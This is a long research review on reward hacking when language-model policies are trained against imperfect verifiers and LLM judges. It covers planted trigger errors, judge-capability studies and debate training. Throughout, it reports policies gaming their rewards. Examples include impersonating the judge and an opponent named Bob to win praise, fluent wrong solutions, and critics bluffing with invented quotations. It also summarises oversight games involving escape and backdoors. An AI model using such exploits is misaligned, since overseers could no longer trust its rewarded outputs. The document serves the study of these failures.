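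All the policies had about 4 billion parameters, and the task was narrow. Computing selection error also requires the true reward, which most developers don't have. They would need people to label pairs of outputs that include the behavior the policy later learns. The researchers caught padding in this audit because they had included explanations that cite every feature.

### Errors unrelated to what the policy writes

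Several studies conclude that policies can tolerate very unreliable verifiers. Most of them tested random errors, which a policy can't learn to cause. Gupta and Joshi explain why such errors may only slow learning. Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability *a* and rejects a right one with probability *b*. The average reward is *a* for wrong answers and 1 − *b* for right ones, so the difference is

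J = 1 − a − b

Under GRPO, this difference determines what the policy learns on average. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, J is 0.7, so right answers still receive more reward than wrong ones. The policy learns nothing when J is 0 and learns to give wrong answers when J is negative. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the strength of the signal.

In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a verifier that inverted its verdicts on 40% of the questions (J = 0.2). The model still reached 72.0% on MATH problems, compared with 75.9% when the verifier made no errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the verifier inverted its verdicts on 30% of the questions (J = 0.4), where the theory predicts only slower learning.

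Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs. For each question, they inverted the test results for all the answers with probability *p*. Inverting the results reverses every advantage in that question's group of answers, so the average training signal is 1 − 2*p* times the true one. The policy scored 89.0% without noise and stayed within 1 point of that at noise rates up to 20%. At 20%, the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The policy lost 2 points at 30%, and its performance dropped substantially at 40%.

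Noise did more harm when it changed the order of answers within a group. Inverting the results for 10% of individual answers lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, while inverting 10% of whole groups lowered it only to 89.1%.

These experiments can't fully support the claim in the paper's title, because Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time, so the policy had nothing to exploit. They also trained a policy against a 4-billion-parameter judge that predicted the test results. The policy's true score peaked at 70.4% and then fell while the judge's reward rose.

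Errors tied to particular questions can also be hard to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which incomplete program tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. Wrong answer keys did more harm. When researchers replaced 10% of the correct keys with a model's own wrong answers, accuracy fell by 1.5 points. When they replaced all of them, it fell by 9.8 points.

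It is unclear whether random false positives or random false negatives are worse. In one comparison at J = 0.3, a policy scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives. But Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment on GSM8K in which false negatives did more damage.

### Errors the policy can trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random verifier errors with systematic ones, which depend on what the policy writes. They trained policies to add and subtract decimals, a task with exact answers, and planted one error at a time in the verifier. The table gives the percentage of test problems the policies solved after training. Before training, Qwen solved 20.6% and OLMo 16.2%.

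| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

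The policies could avoid systematic false negatives. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both still learned arithmetic, but later.

Systematic false positives did lasting damage, but how much depended on the behavior that came with the trigger. "Certainly" is a harmless opening, and the policy that used it still did mostly correct arithmetic, but it stopped improving because it already received full reward. With "python", the policy wrote code it could not run and then gave an arbitrary number, so training reinforced a habit that produced wrong answers.

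Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, which is the average true-reward advantage of outputs that contain the trigger. It is negative if those outputs are worse than the rest. They tested about 60 three-word phrases as triggers in OLMo, and four showed the pattern.

| Trigger | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
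| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

A common trigger found mainly in bad outputs caused collapse. With the trigger "reason step by", for example, the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. Rare triggers found mainly in bad outputs tended to disappear as the policy learned to solve the problems. Triggers found in good outputs spread along with the correct method and led to a plateau. The biases planted by Wang and colleagues behaved similarly. Self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, took the longest to spread.

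The verifier's initial error rate did not predict how well the policies turned out. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both, it made fewer errors at first, but the policies ended up worse, especially OLMo. The one-sided errors probably taught them to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Selection error might have been a better predictor because it measures how often a verifier ranks a worse output above a better one, but no one has calculated it for these verifiers.

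The results held across three random seeds, and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same pattern. But the planted errors were simple and consistent. When "python" earned a false reward only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, and training was almost normal.

### When reward rises as correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give an exact condition for reward hacking under a fixed verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Let *p* be the share of outputs the verifier accepts, which is also the average reward, and *q* the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The share of all outputs that are right is then *p*(1 − *q*). In their model, which treats training as a smooth process, reward rises while correctness falls over some period if and only if,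 at some moment,

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

The left side is the correctness lost when a larger share of accepted outputs is wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained when the verifier accepts more outputs. Suppose the verifier accepts 50 of 100 outputs, 5 of them wrong, and later accepts 60, 18 of them wrong. The reward rises from 0.50 to 0.60, but the number of accepted right answers falls from 45 to 42.

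This condition describes hacking, and a second result identifies two reasons why *q* grows. First, accepted errors contribute to the reward in proportion to how common they already are, so they tend to reinforce themselves. Second, a change that favors right answers over rejected ones may favor accepted errors even more. For example, if right answers are usually longer than rejected ones and accepted errors are longer still, training toward length favors the errors. The second effect can also lower *q*, and can do so by enough to outweigh the first.

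Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone can't reveal whether accepted outputs are wrong, because the verifier would have given the same verdicts if they were all right. Researchers have still found exploits by reading outputs, because a reader who recognizes that "Thought Process:" doesn't answer the question adds information about correctness.

Moya and colleagues propose checking some accepted outputs for correctness and using the results to adjust each update. In their experiments, which included a language model, this reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers. Egashira and colleagues tried the simpler remedy of replacing the faulty verifier with the exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact verifier on every tenth update was mostly enough to prevent a plateau, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second update. In most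 cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct answers.

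## Judge capability against the gap between judge and policy

An obvious precaution against reward hacking is to use a judge more capable than the policy. Whether that helps depends on what drives the exploitation. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Haosen Wang, 2026) distinguishes two accounts. On the gap account, exploitation depends on how much more capable the judge is than the policy, so a developer would have to replace even a good judge as the policy catches up with it. On the judge account, exploitation depends on how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, whatever policy it grades, so a poor judge would be dangerous even when the policy is far weaker.

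### Oversight as a contest

The gap account draws on a model from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehavior, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each language model receives one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, and the outcome depends only on the difference:

chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini rating − Guard rating) ÷ 400))

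A Guard with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues then relate these ratings to general capability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They describe the relationship as a curve that is flat while a model is too weak to play the game, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again once extra ability brings no advantage.

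This produces the gap account only if both ratings rise equally fast with general capability, because adding the same amount of ability to both sides then doesn't change the result. If the Houdini's rating doesn't rise at all, the result depends on the Guard alone, which amounts to the judge account.

Engels and colleagues found both patterns, and others, in four games. In Debate, where two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, the judge's rating generally rose with capability while the debaters' stayed flat. The same happened in a role-played escape from a fictional AI company. In the party game Mafia, both ratings rose, but the Guard's rose faster. When the Houdini had to hide a backdoor in a program, its rating rose faster than the Guard's, but only because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, even though their backdoors were no harder to spot.

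So the gap account has mixed support even in the paper it comes from. The models in these games were also prompted, not trained, to play against their overseers, so the ratings don't show what a policy can learn from thousands of graded answers.

### Why most comparisons can't separate the accounts

Training one policy against a series of increasingly capable judges cannot show whether a drop in hacking comes from the judges' capability or from their lead over the policy, because both increase together. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) used this kind of design with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and eight different verifiers, rewarding text to which the verifier assigned high probability. The policy generally improved more with more capable verifiers, but the study did not measure hacking.

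Keeping the judge fixed and changing the policy is more informative, because it changes the gap without changing the judge. Gao and colleagues did this with two policy sizes and found almost no difference. But a larger policy also makes fewer and different mistakes and may learn at a different speed, so the gap might not be the cause of any difference that does appear.

The cleaner comparison uses pairings of policy and judge with similar gaps but different judges. If exploitation depends on the gap, it should be similar in both pairings, but if it depends on the judge's own capability, it should be lower with the better judge. When the pairing with the worse judge also has the larger gap, the two explanations predict opposite results.

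### Twelve pairings on grade-school mathematics

Wang trained two policies, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on GSM8K problems. After initial training on 2,000 worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems, respectively. The eight judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each judged whether the policy's final answer was correct, without seeing a reference answer or writing out any reasoning. The reward was based on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No" in the judge's output. Wang ran GRPO two to four times on each of 12 of the 16 possible policy-judge pairings, with 150 to 250 updates per run.

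AUC (area under the curve) measures a judge's quality as the chance that it scores a right answer higher than a wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUC of 1. The selection error used by Arunkumar and colleagues equals one minus the AUC when applied to right and wrong answers. Wang measured AUC on the policy's own answers before training, so the same judge can have a different AUC with each policy.

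For exploitation, Wang set a threshold for each pairing so that the judge initially accepted 80% of right answers, then tracked its false-positive rate. The fooled fraction expresses how far that rate has moved from its starting value toward 100%:

fooled fraction = (current rate − starting rate) ÷ (1 − starting rate)

With the 1.5B policy and the Qwen2.5-7B judge, the rate rose from 21.8% to 54%, so the fooled fraction was (0.54 − 0.218) ÷ (1 − 0.218), or 0.41. Wang measures the depth of exploitation as the average fooled fraction over updates 101 to 150, and its pace as the number of updates the fraction takes to reach 0.3 or 0.5.

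### Fluent wrong solutions

The wrong answers that these judges accepted had none of the usual warning signs. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but then added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The Qwen2.5-7B judge, the best of the eight, scored this solution 0.82 out of 1.

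Wang and an AI agent read 220 of the answers that the judges accepted but the answer key marked wrong. Of these, 127 had a wrong plan (for example, one with a missing step), 54 contained an arithmetic slip, and 28 relied on a misread quantity. Weaker judges did not accept noticeably more arithmetic slips than stronger ones. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average than those it rejected, so padding does not explain why the judges accepted wrong answers.

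Before training, the smaller policy already wrote short, fluent, wrong solutions like these, and the judges accepted some of them. Training made the accepted kind more common.

### Higher acceptance without higher accuracy

The share of held-out answers that the judge accepted rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. With the Qwen2.5-3B judge, for example, it rose from 57% to 91% for the smaller policy. But averaged over each pairing's runs, accuracy on the same problems rose by no more than 4 points in any pairing, and a change that small could easily be chance with 200 problems. Accuracy fell with weaker judges. The smaller policy's accuracy dropped from 33% to 9% with Qwen2.5-1.5B as the judge and to 2% with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo.

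A developer watching the training answers could have missed this, because their accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. Those answers were sampled at random, whereas Wang tested the policy by always taking the most probable token. After 50 updates with the Qwen2.5-3B judge, the larger policy's accuracy on held-out problems had risen by 23 points when its answers were sampled, but by only 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error, when it always took the most probable token. The policy had mostly become more consistent in giving answers it already favored. This helps anyone who samples from the policy, but it is not much evidence of new ability.

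As a control, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward, twice per policy, and tested the results on 500 problems. The larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so it missed a real improvement when trained on the judges' rewards. The smaller policy, used in seven of the 12 pairings, gained 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9), so it might have learned little in 150 updates from any reward. The weakest judges' rewards still caused its collapse, since it did not collapse when trained with the answer key, ending at 32%.

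### Depth and pace

The table lists the pairings by judge AUC. The gap is Wang's measure of the judge's lead over the policy, logit(AUC) − logit(policy's initial accuracy), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

| Judge | Policy | AUC | Gap | Updates until fooled fraction reached 0.3 | Fooled fraction, updates 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 2.75 | 49 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 1.49 | 45 | 0.41 |
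| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 2.40 | 17 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 2.38 | 23 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 2.29 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.99 | 23 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 1.87 | 19 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 1.86 | 13 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 1.76 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 0.41 | 18 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.39 | 34 | 0.80 |
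| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.29 | 17 | 0.97 |

Judges with a higher AUC were generally harder to exploit deeply. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.69 between AUC and the final fooled fraction (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between the judge-policy gap and the fooled fraction was −0.30, and its interval included zero.

Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less. Zhao and colleagues found the reverse for near-empty answers, where the largest Qwen judges were among the worst. A judge has to follow the reasoning to catch a wrong sum, and larger models are better at that.

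Across model families, a judge's size was a poor predictor of how often it was fooled. Against the same policy, the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended with fooled fractions of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo). Even the Qwen judge, which did best, was accepting about half of all wrong answers by the end.

Before training against the 3B judge, Wang chose two comparisons between policy-judge pairings in which the pairing with the larger gap had the worse judge. The first compares the 0.5B policy with the 3B judge (a gap of 2.40) to the 1.5B policy with the 7B judge (1.49). If the gap account were right, the 0.5B policy should have taken at least as long to exploit its judge. Instead, it reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 about 2.6 times sooner and 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. The second compares the 0.5B policy with the 1.5B judge (1.76) to the 1.5B policy with the 3B judge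 (0.99). The 0.5B policy again exploited its judge sooner, by factors of 1.6 and 1.9.

Comparing the two policies under the same judge also does little to support the gap account, which predicts that the larger policy, with its smaller gap, will reach a fooled fraction of 0.3 sooner. The larger policy took longer with three of the four judges that graded both policies, and nearly twice as long with Llama-3.2-3B. If these differences are real, they also count against an account based on the judge alone.

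Across the 12 pairings, the correlations for AUC and for Wang's gap do not differ significantly for either depth or pace, so the statistics can't establish which measure is better. The gap is the logit of the AUC minus a constant for each policy, so both measures rank judges identically when the policy is the same. They can rank pairings differently only when the policies differ.

Only one judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than the policy it graded. It solved about as many problems as that 1.5B policy (58.5% compared with 61%). Its fooled fraction rose about as fast as that of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which shows no sign of extra harm from the judge's small size, but both fractions ended at the same level, close to 1, leaving almost no room for a smaller judge to do worse. Qwen3-0.6B also did much worse than Llama-3.2-3B even though the two had nearly the same AUC with the same policy, so AUC doesn't capture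 everything that matters about a judge.

### Predicting exploitation before training

If AUC determines how deeply a policy exploits a judge, developers could screen judges without a training run. Wang tried to improve on AUC by comparing eight other statistics on the first eight pairings. The best one measured how steeply the chance of a right answer rises with the judge's score. Wang fixed the resulting predictions before training the smaller policy against three new judges (Llama-3.1-8B and the two OLMo models).

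The test was inconclusive. AUC ranked the three judges correctly, while the new statistic reversed one pair. A random ranking of three judges would be correct one time in six, so this is only weak evidence for AUC, but it gives no reason to prefer the new statistic, which is more complicated.

AUC also may not work for other kinds of judges. Wang's judges were general-purpose models with no special training for the role. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a verifier that improved on static tests and then collapsed in training.

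### How much weight the study can bear

Wang's study has the right design for the question but is small. It covers one task, one prompt and one training recipe, with policies of at most 1.5 billion parameters. Wang treated the two pairs as descriptive comparisons from the start, but added the 0.3 threshold and the measure of depth after seeing some of the results. When Wang remeasured the policies' initial accuracy, it was 2 to 3 points lower than in the training logs, for unknown reasons. The answer checker also marked some correct answers wrong, mostly when the 1.5B policy was paired with the 7B judge. Correcting this lowers that pairing's fooled fraction from 0.41 to 0.37, which makes the first pair slightly more favorable to the judge account.

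It is also a single-author preprint for which an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote and ran the code, computed the statistics and wrote the manuscript. Wang directed the work, designed each stage, and checked the numbers and sample answers. The model wrote a plan for each stage from Wang's design before the runs began, and the paper reports the deviations from those plans. This is more open than many papers are, but it doesn't replace an independent check. The experiments took about 67 hours on A100 graphics processors, so repeating them with more seeds would take little compute.

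### Wider ranges of model size

The creative-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues supports the same conclusion on a larger scale. According to Wang's description of a 2025 version of the paper, they varied both the policy and the judge between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters and found that the judge's size mattered most, even when the judge was already far larger than the policy. The ICLR conference did not accept that version, and the researchers used a gold model, not people, to determine which stories were better.

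Older work gives more reason to worry about the policy's ability. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated settings, including road traffic and a COVID outbreak, with nine flawed, handwritten reward formulas. They varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting. With five of the nine formulas, more capable agents earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one.

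In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average commute, but the reward was for high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge their cars smoothly onto a highway, while larger ones stopped the cars on the ramp. Highway traffic then no longer had to slow down for merging cars, so the average speed rose even though the cars on the ramp were stuck. The behavior changed abruptly at a certain network size, as it did with three other reward formulas.

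Greater capability did not always lower the true score. In the Atari game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks also got higher true scores because they flew better.

These agents were rewarded by fixed formulas rather than language models, so the results don't show how good a judge has to be. But they show why comparing policies across a narrow range of sizes can mislead. Wang's policies differ in size by a factor of three, and those of Gao and colleagues by a factor of five. A threshold like the one in the traffic simulation could lie well outside either range.

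### When one model is both policy and judge

In Zhou's experiments, each Qwen3 model trained on its own reference-free verdicts, so the judge was never larger than the policy. The table gives the results in percent for four model sizes, averaged over three seeds on 128 test problems.

| Model size | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers accepted after | Acceptance minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
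| 1.7B | 18.0 | 15.9 | 79.4 | 63.5 |
| 4B | 30.5 | 29.9 | 90.9 | 60.9 |
| 8B | 32.0 | 33.1 | 95.1 | 62.0 |
| 14B | 42.2 | 39.1 | 92.2 | 53.1 |

The larger models were not much harder to exploit, as they should have been if a better judge were enough. The last column falls only at 14 billion parameters, and a ceiling on its values is a simpler explanation for that drop than a better judge. Acceptance can't exceed 100%, so as long as accuracy stays flat, the last column can't exceed the percentage of answers that were wrong at the start. The 14B model reached 92% of its ceiling of 57.8, while the 1.7B model reached only 77% of its own.

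This is the best evidence for the gap account among these experiments, but it has two weaknesses. Before training, the larger models were not consistently better judges. They accepted between 44% and 67% of wrong answers, and the 14B model accepted more than the 8B. Zhou also made the policies answer in a format that suppressed their reasoning. The 4B model solves 93% of the problems when it can reason, so the policy was weaker than its size suggests.

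The ceiling suggests that how often the policy is wrong also matters, and neither account includes this. When Zhou let the 4B policy reason, it started at 84% accuracy, and acceptance ended only 8.6 points above accuracy. There was no hacking on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions where it started at 89%.

Zhou also checked that the judge's reward was the cause. When the reward was exact agreement with the answer key, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 3 points and left the judge's acceptance rate almost unchanged. When the reward came from the judge, the acceptance rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat.

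One round of training made the 4B policy's wrong answers more convincing to other judges as well. Zhou had several models grade wrong answers from before and after that round.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |

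As in Wang's study, larger judges within one model family accepted fewer wrong answers, and a judge's family mattered at least as much as its size. But a judge 3.5 times as large as the policy still accepted three-quarters of the wrong answers.

A repeat with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge shows that two to four runs per pairing are too few. Three of five seeds ended in hacking, with the judge accepting 75% to 82% of wrong answers, up from 54%. The other two seeds showed no rise.

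### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's largest improvement came from changing the judge's procedure rather than its size. When told to recompute the solution and reject when uncertain, the Qwen3-4B judge still accepted 71.9% of the policy's wrong answers after training. Zhou then made the judge write its own final answer before comparing, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%, although the judge could see the policy's solution throughout. A judge that solved the problem without seeing the policy's solution did about equally well.

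This is because a wrong answer can now succeed only if the judge independently makes the same mistake, so the false-positive rate can't exceed the judge's own error rate, which was 7% here. In Zhou's runs with the Gemma policy, the judge that solved problems first also had 2,048 tokens to work with, compared with 256 for an ordinary judge, so some of the gain there may come from longer reasoning.

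Zhou trained the 4B policy with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's solution. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three seeds. Accuracy stayed flat, as it largely had with the answer key, so the method prevented hacking but didn't teach the policy much in these short runs. The method also needs a final answer that a program can match, so it can't be used for essays or most advice.

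Having the judge write its own solution first works only if the judge can solve the task. On programming problems, Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs written by a 1.7-billion-parameter model, then measured how much more often the judges accepted their picks than the picks passed hidden tests. Writing a solution first cut this excess from 37.8 to 22.7 points for an 8B judge, but raised it from 58.8 to 63.7 for a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

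## Training against a judge weaker than the policy

Developers who use an existing model to grade its more capable successor will eventually give the judge problems that it can't solve itself. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate for this situation in 2018. Two models argue in front of a judge, which decides which one is right.

Most early debate experiments trained no models and measured only whether a judge's verdicts improved after it read a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarizes this work as finding that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton found weak or no effects when the judge could see everything. Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from debaters quoting the passage, which doesn't make a judge better at checking an answer.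 Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did train their debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, and judges became more accurate. But the debaters argued for assigned answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate improves the answers a policy chooses for itself.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.)

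### The solver on its own

The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The problems resembled AIME competition problems, and half of them were used only for validation. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so the judge became the weaker model during training.

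In the baseline, the policy reasoned in private and then wrote a visible solution. The judge read the question and the solution, without a reference answer, and decided whether the final answer was correct. Kenton and colleagues sampled eight verdicts per solution and set the reward to the fraction that accepted it. A comparison run instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, to show how much the policy could learn from correct verdicts.

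They measured the judge's accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers it rejects. In a hypothetical example, a policy gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. The judge at first accepts 65 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.74. Later it accepts 68 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones, and the MCC falls to 0.29. The average reward rises from 0.71 to 0.92, although the policy is right as often as before.

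The baseline followed this pattern and then got worse. The policy's validation accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while its reward kept rising and the judge's MCC fell steadily.

The policy had learned to impersonate the judge and an opponent called Bob, adding remarks to its solutions in which Bob found no flaws or the judge praised the logic. The judge's prompt mentioned Bob, who stood to win if the solution was wrong, but he took no part in the baseline. The impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

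In one problem, a secretary always types the top letter on a pile. The boss delivers nine letters during the day, letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The policy assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and comes first, which gives 2⁷, or 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive when part of the pile is gone, and including these cases gives 704. The policy described at length how easy its answer was to follow, and the judge accepted the solution.

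Exploits like this carry over easily to new problems. The gap between training and validation reward was much larger with the answer key than with the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that one trick may work on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a policy could learn an exploit from a few vulnerable problems and then use it on most others.

### Adding a critic

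In the two-turn debate, the same policy plays both sides with different prompts. As the solver, it writes a solution as before. As the critic, it reads the question and the visible solution, reasons in private, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge reads both texts and again decides only whether the solver's final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favor, and the critic's reward is the rest, so if six of eight verdicts favor the solver, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. A critique over the word limit incurs a penalty.

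The three-turn debate adds a rebuttal by the solver, and this rebuttal earns the same reward as the solution. For each problem, the training procedure picks one turn at random, keeps the earlier turns fixed and compares several versions of the chosen turn. After training, developers would keep only the solver's first turn. According to the team's blog post about the paper, the critic exists to produce an accurate reward, so even lying is acceptable as long as the solver's answers improve.

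A critic can help a weak judge because checking a criticism is often easier than finding an error. In Wang's example, a solution adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31. A critic could point to that sum, and the judge would only have to redo it. The critic keeps learning while the judge stays frozen, so whenever the solver finds a new trick, the critic can get more reward by exposing it. However, the critic gets just as much reward when the judge rejects a right answer, so the method depends on true criticisms being more persuasive than false ones.

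The table gives the results on validation problems. The paper reports figures only for the three peaks and shows everything else as curves.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy | Accuracy after the peak | Judge's MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, solver alone | 72.6% | Fell | Fell steadily |
| Judge, two-turn debate | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak | Stable for much longer |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Levelled off | No judge |

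Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the other two peaks. The paper reports a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but describes this figure as overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The comparison pools three baseline runs and four debate runs, and only one run used the answer key.

Holding accuracy after the peak matters more in practice than gaining two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. But part of debate's stability could come from slower training. The debate runs used a learning rate a quarter of the baseline's, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A baseline trained equally slowly might also have taken longer to exploit the judge, but the paper reports no such run.

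Debate also uses more compute, because it takes more steps to reach its peak and each step includes text that developers later discard. The two roles may interfere with each other because they share weights, but giving each role its own weights would double the memory required. Kenton and colleagues tried a less resource-intensive alternative in which the solver wrote short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster.

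### Making the judge weaker still

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the same judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The solver alone exploited this judge very quickly. Two-turn debate made the judge harder to exploit, three-turn debate made it harder still, and the policy's accuracy rose in the same order. Three-turn debate with the weakened judge nearly matched the accuracy of two-turn debate with the ordinary judge. The third turn, a rebuttal, had brought no advantage with the ordinary judge.

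In the two-turn version of the debate, the critic relied mostly on bluffs, including invented quotations and false claims that the solver had misread the problem, and the weakened judge was easily swayed. In the three-turn version, the solver answered with bold type, capitals and accusations. Even so, the judge went back to examining mathematical details, perhaps because it had two conflicting accounts to compare.

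According to the paper's abstract, reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". The experiments support a narrower claim, that a given policy exploits a worse judge faster. Weakening the judge also widens its gap to the policy, so either the judge's own weakness or the size of the gap could explain the result. The paper tests neither a judge more capable than the policy nor several policies under one judge. By contrast with the abstract, the blog post offers the hypothesis that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it.

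In a further test, Kenton and colleagues prompted the solver to give convincing wrong answers. Training overrode the prompt, and the solver went back to solving problems correctly, apparently because that was the easier way to win. Its accuracy peaked at a similar level to before. When they also prompted the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors and the judge did worse, but the solver's accuracy improved about as much as with an ordinary critic. The paper describes this as a mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than a learned habit.

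### Critics that exploit the judge

In preliminary runs without the word limits, the critiques grew long, the critic won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's preference for long text and think that hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training. A short limit prevents this hacking but may also leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle error.

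The limits also failed to make the critic honest. Its usual prompt instructed it to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did by the end. Some of its objections identified real gaps in the solver's reasoning. Others were quibbles, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers, and these seldom won a majority of the verdicts.

The critic struggled partly because the judge was hard to persuade. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and rewarded the critic according to the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. Either the judge's verdicts were too noisy for the critic to learn from, or the judge rarely changed its verdict.

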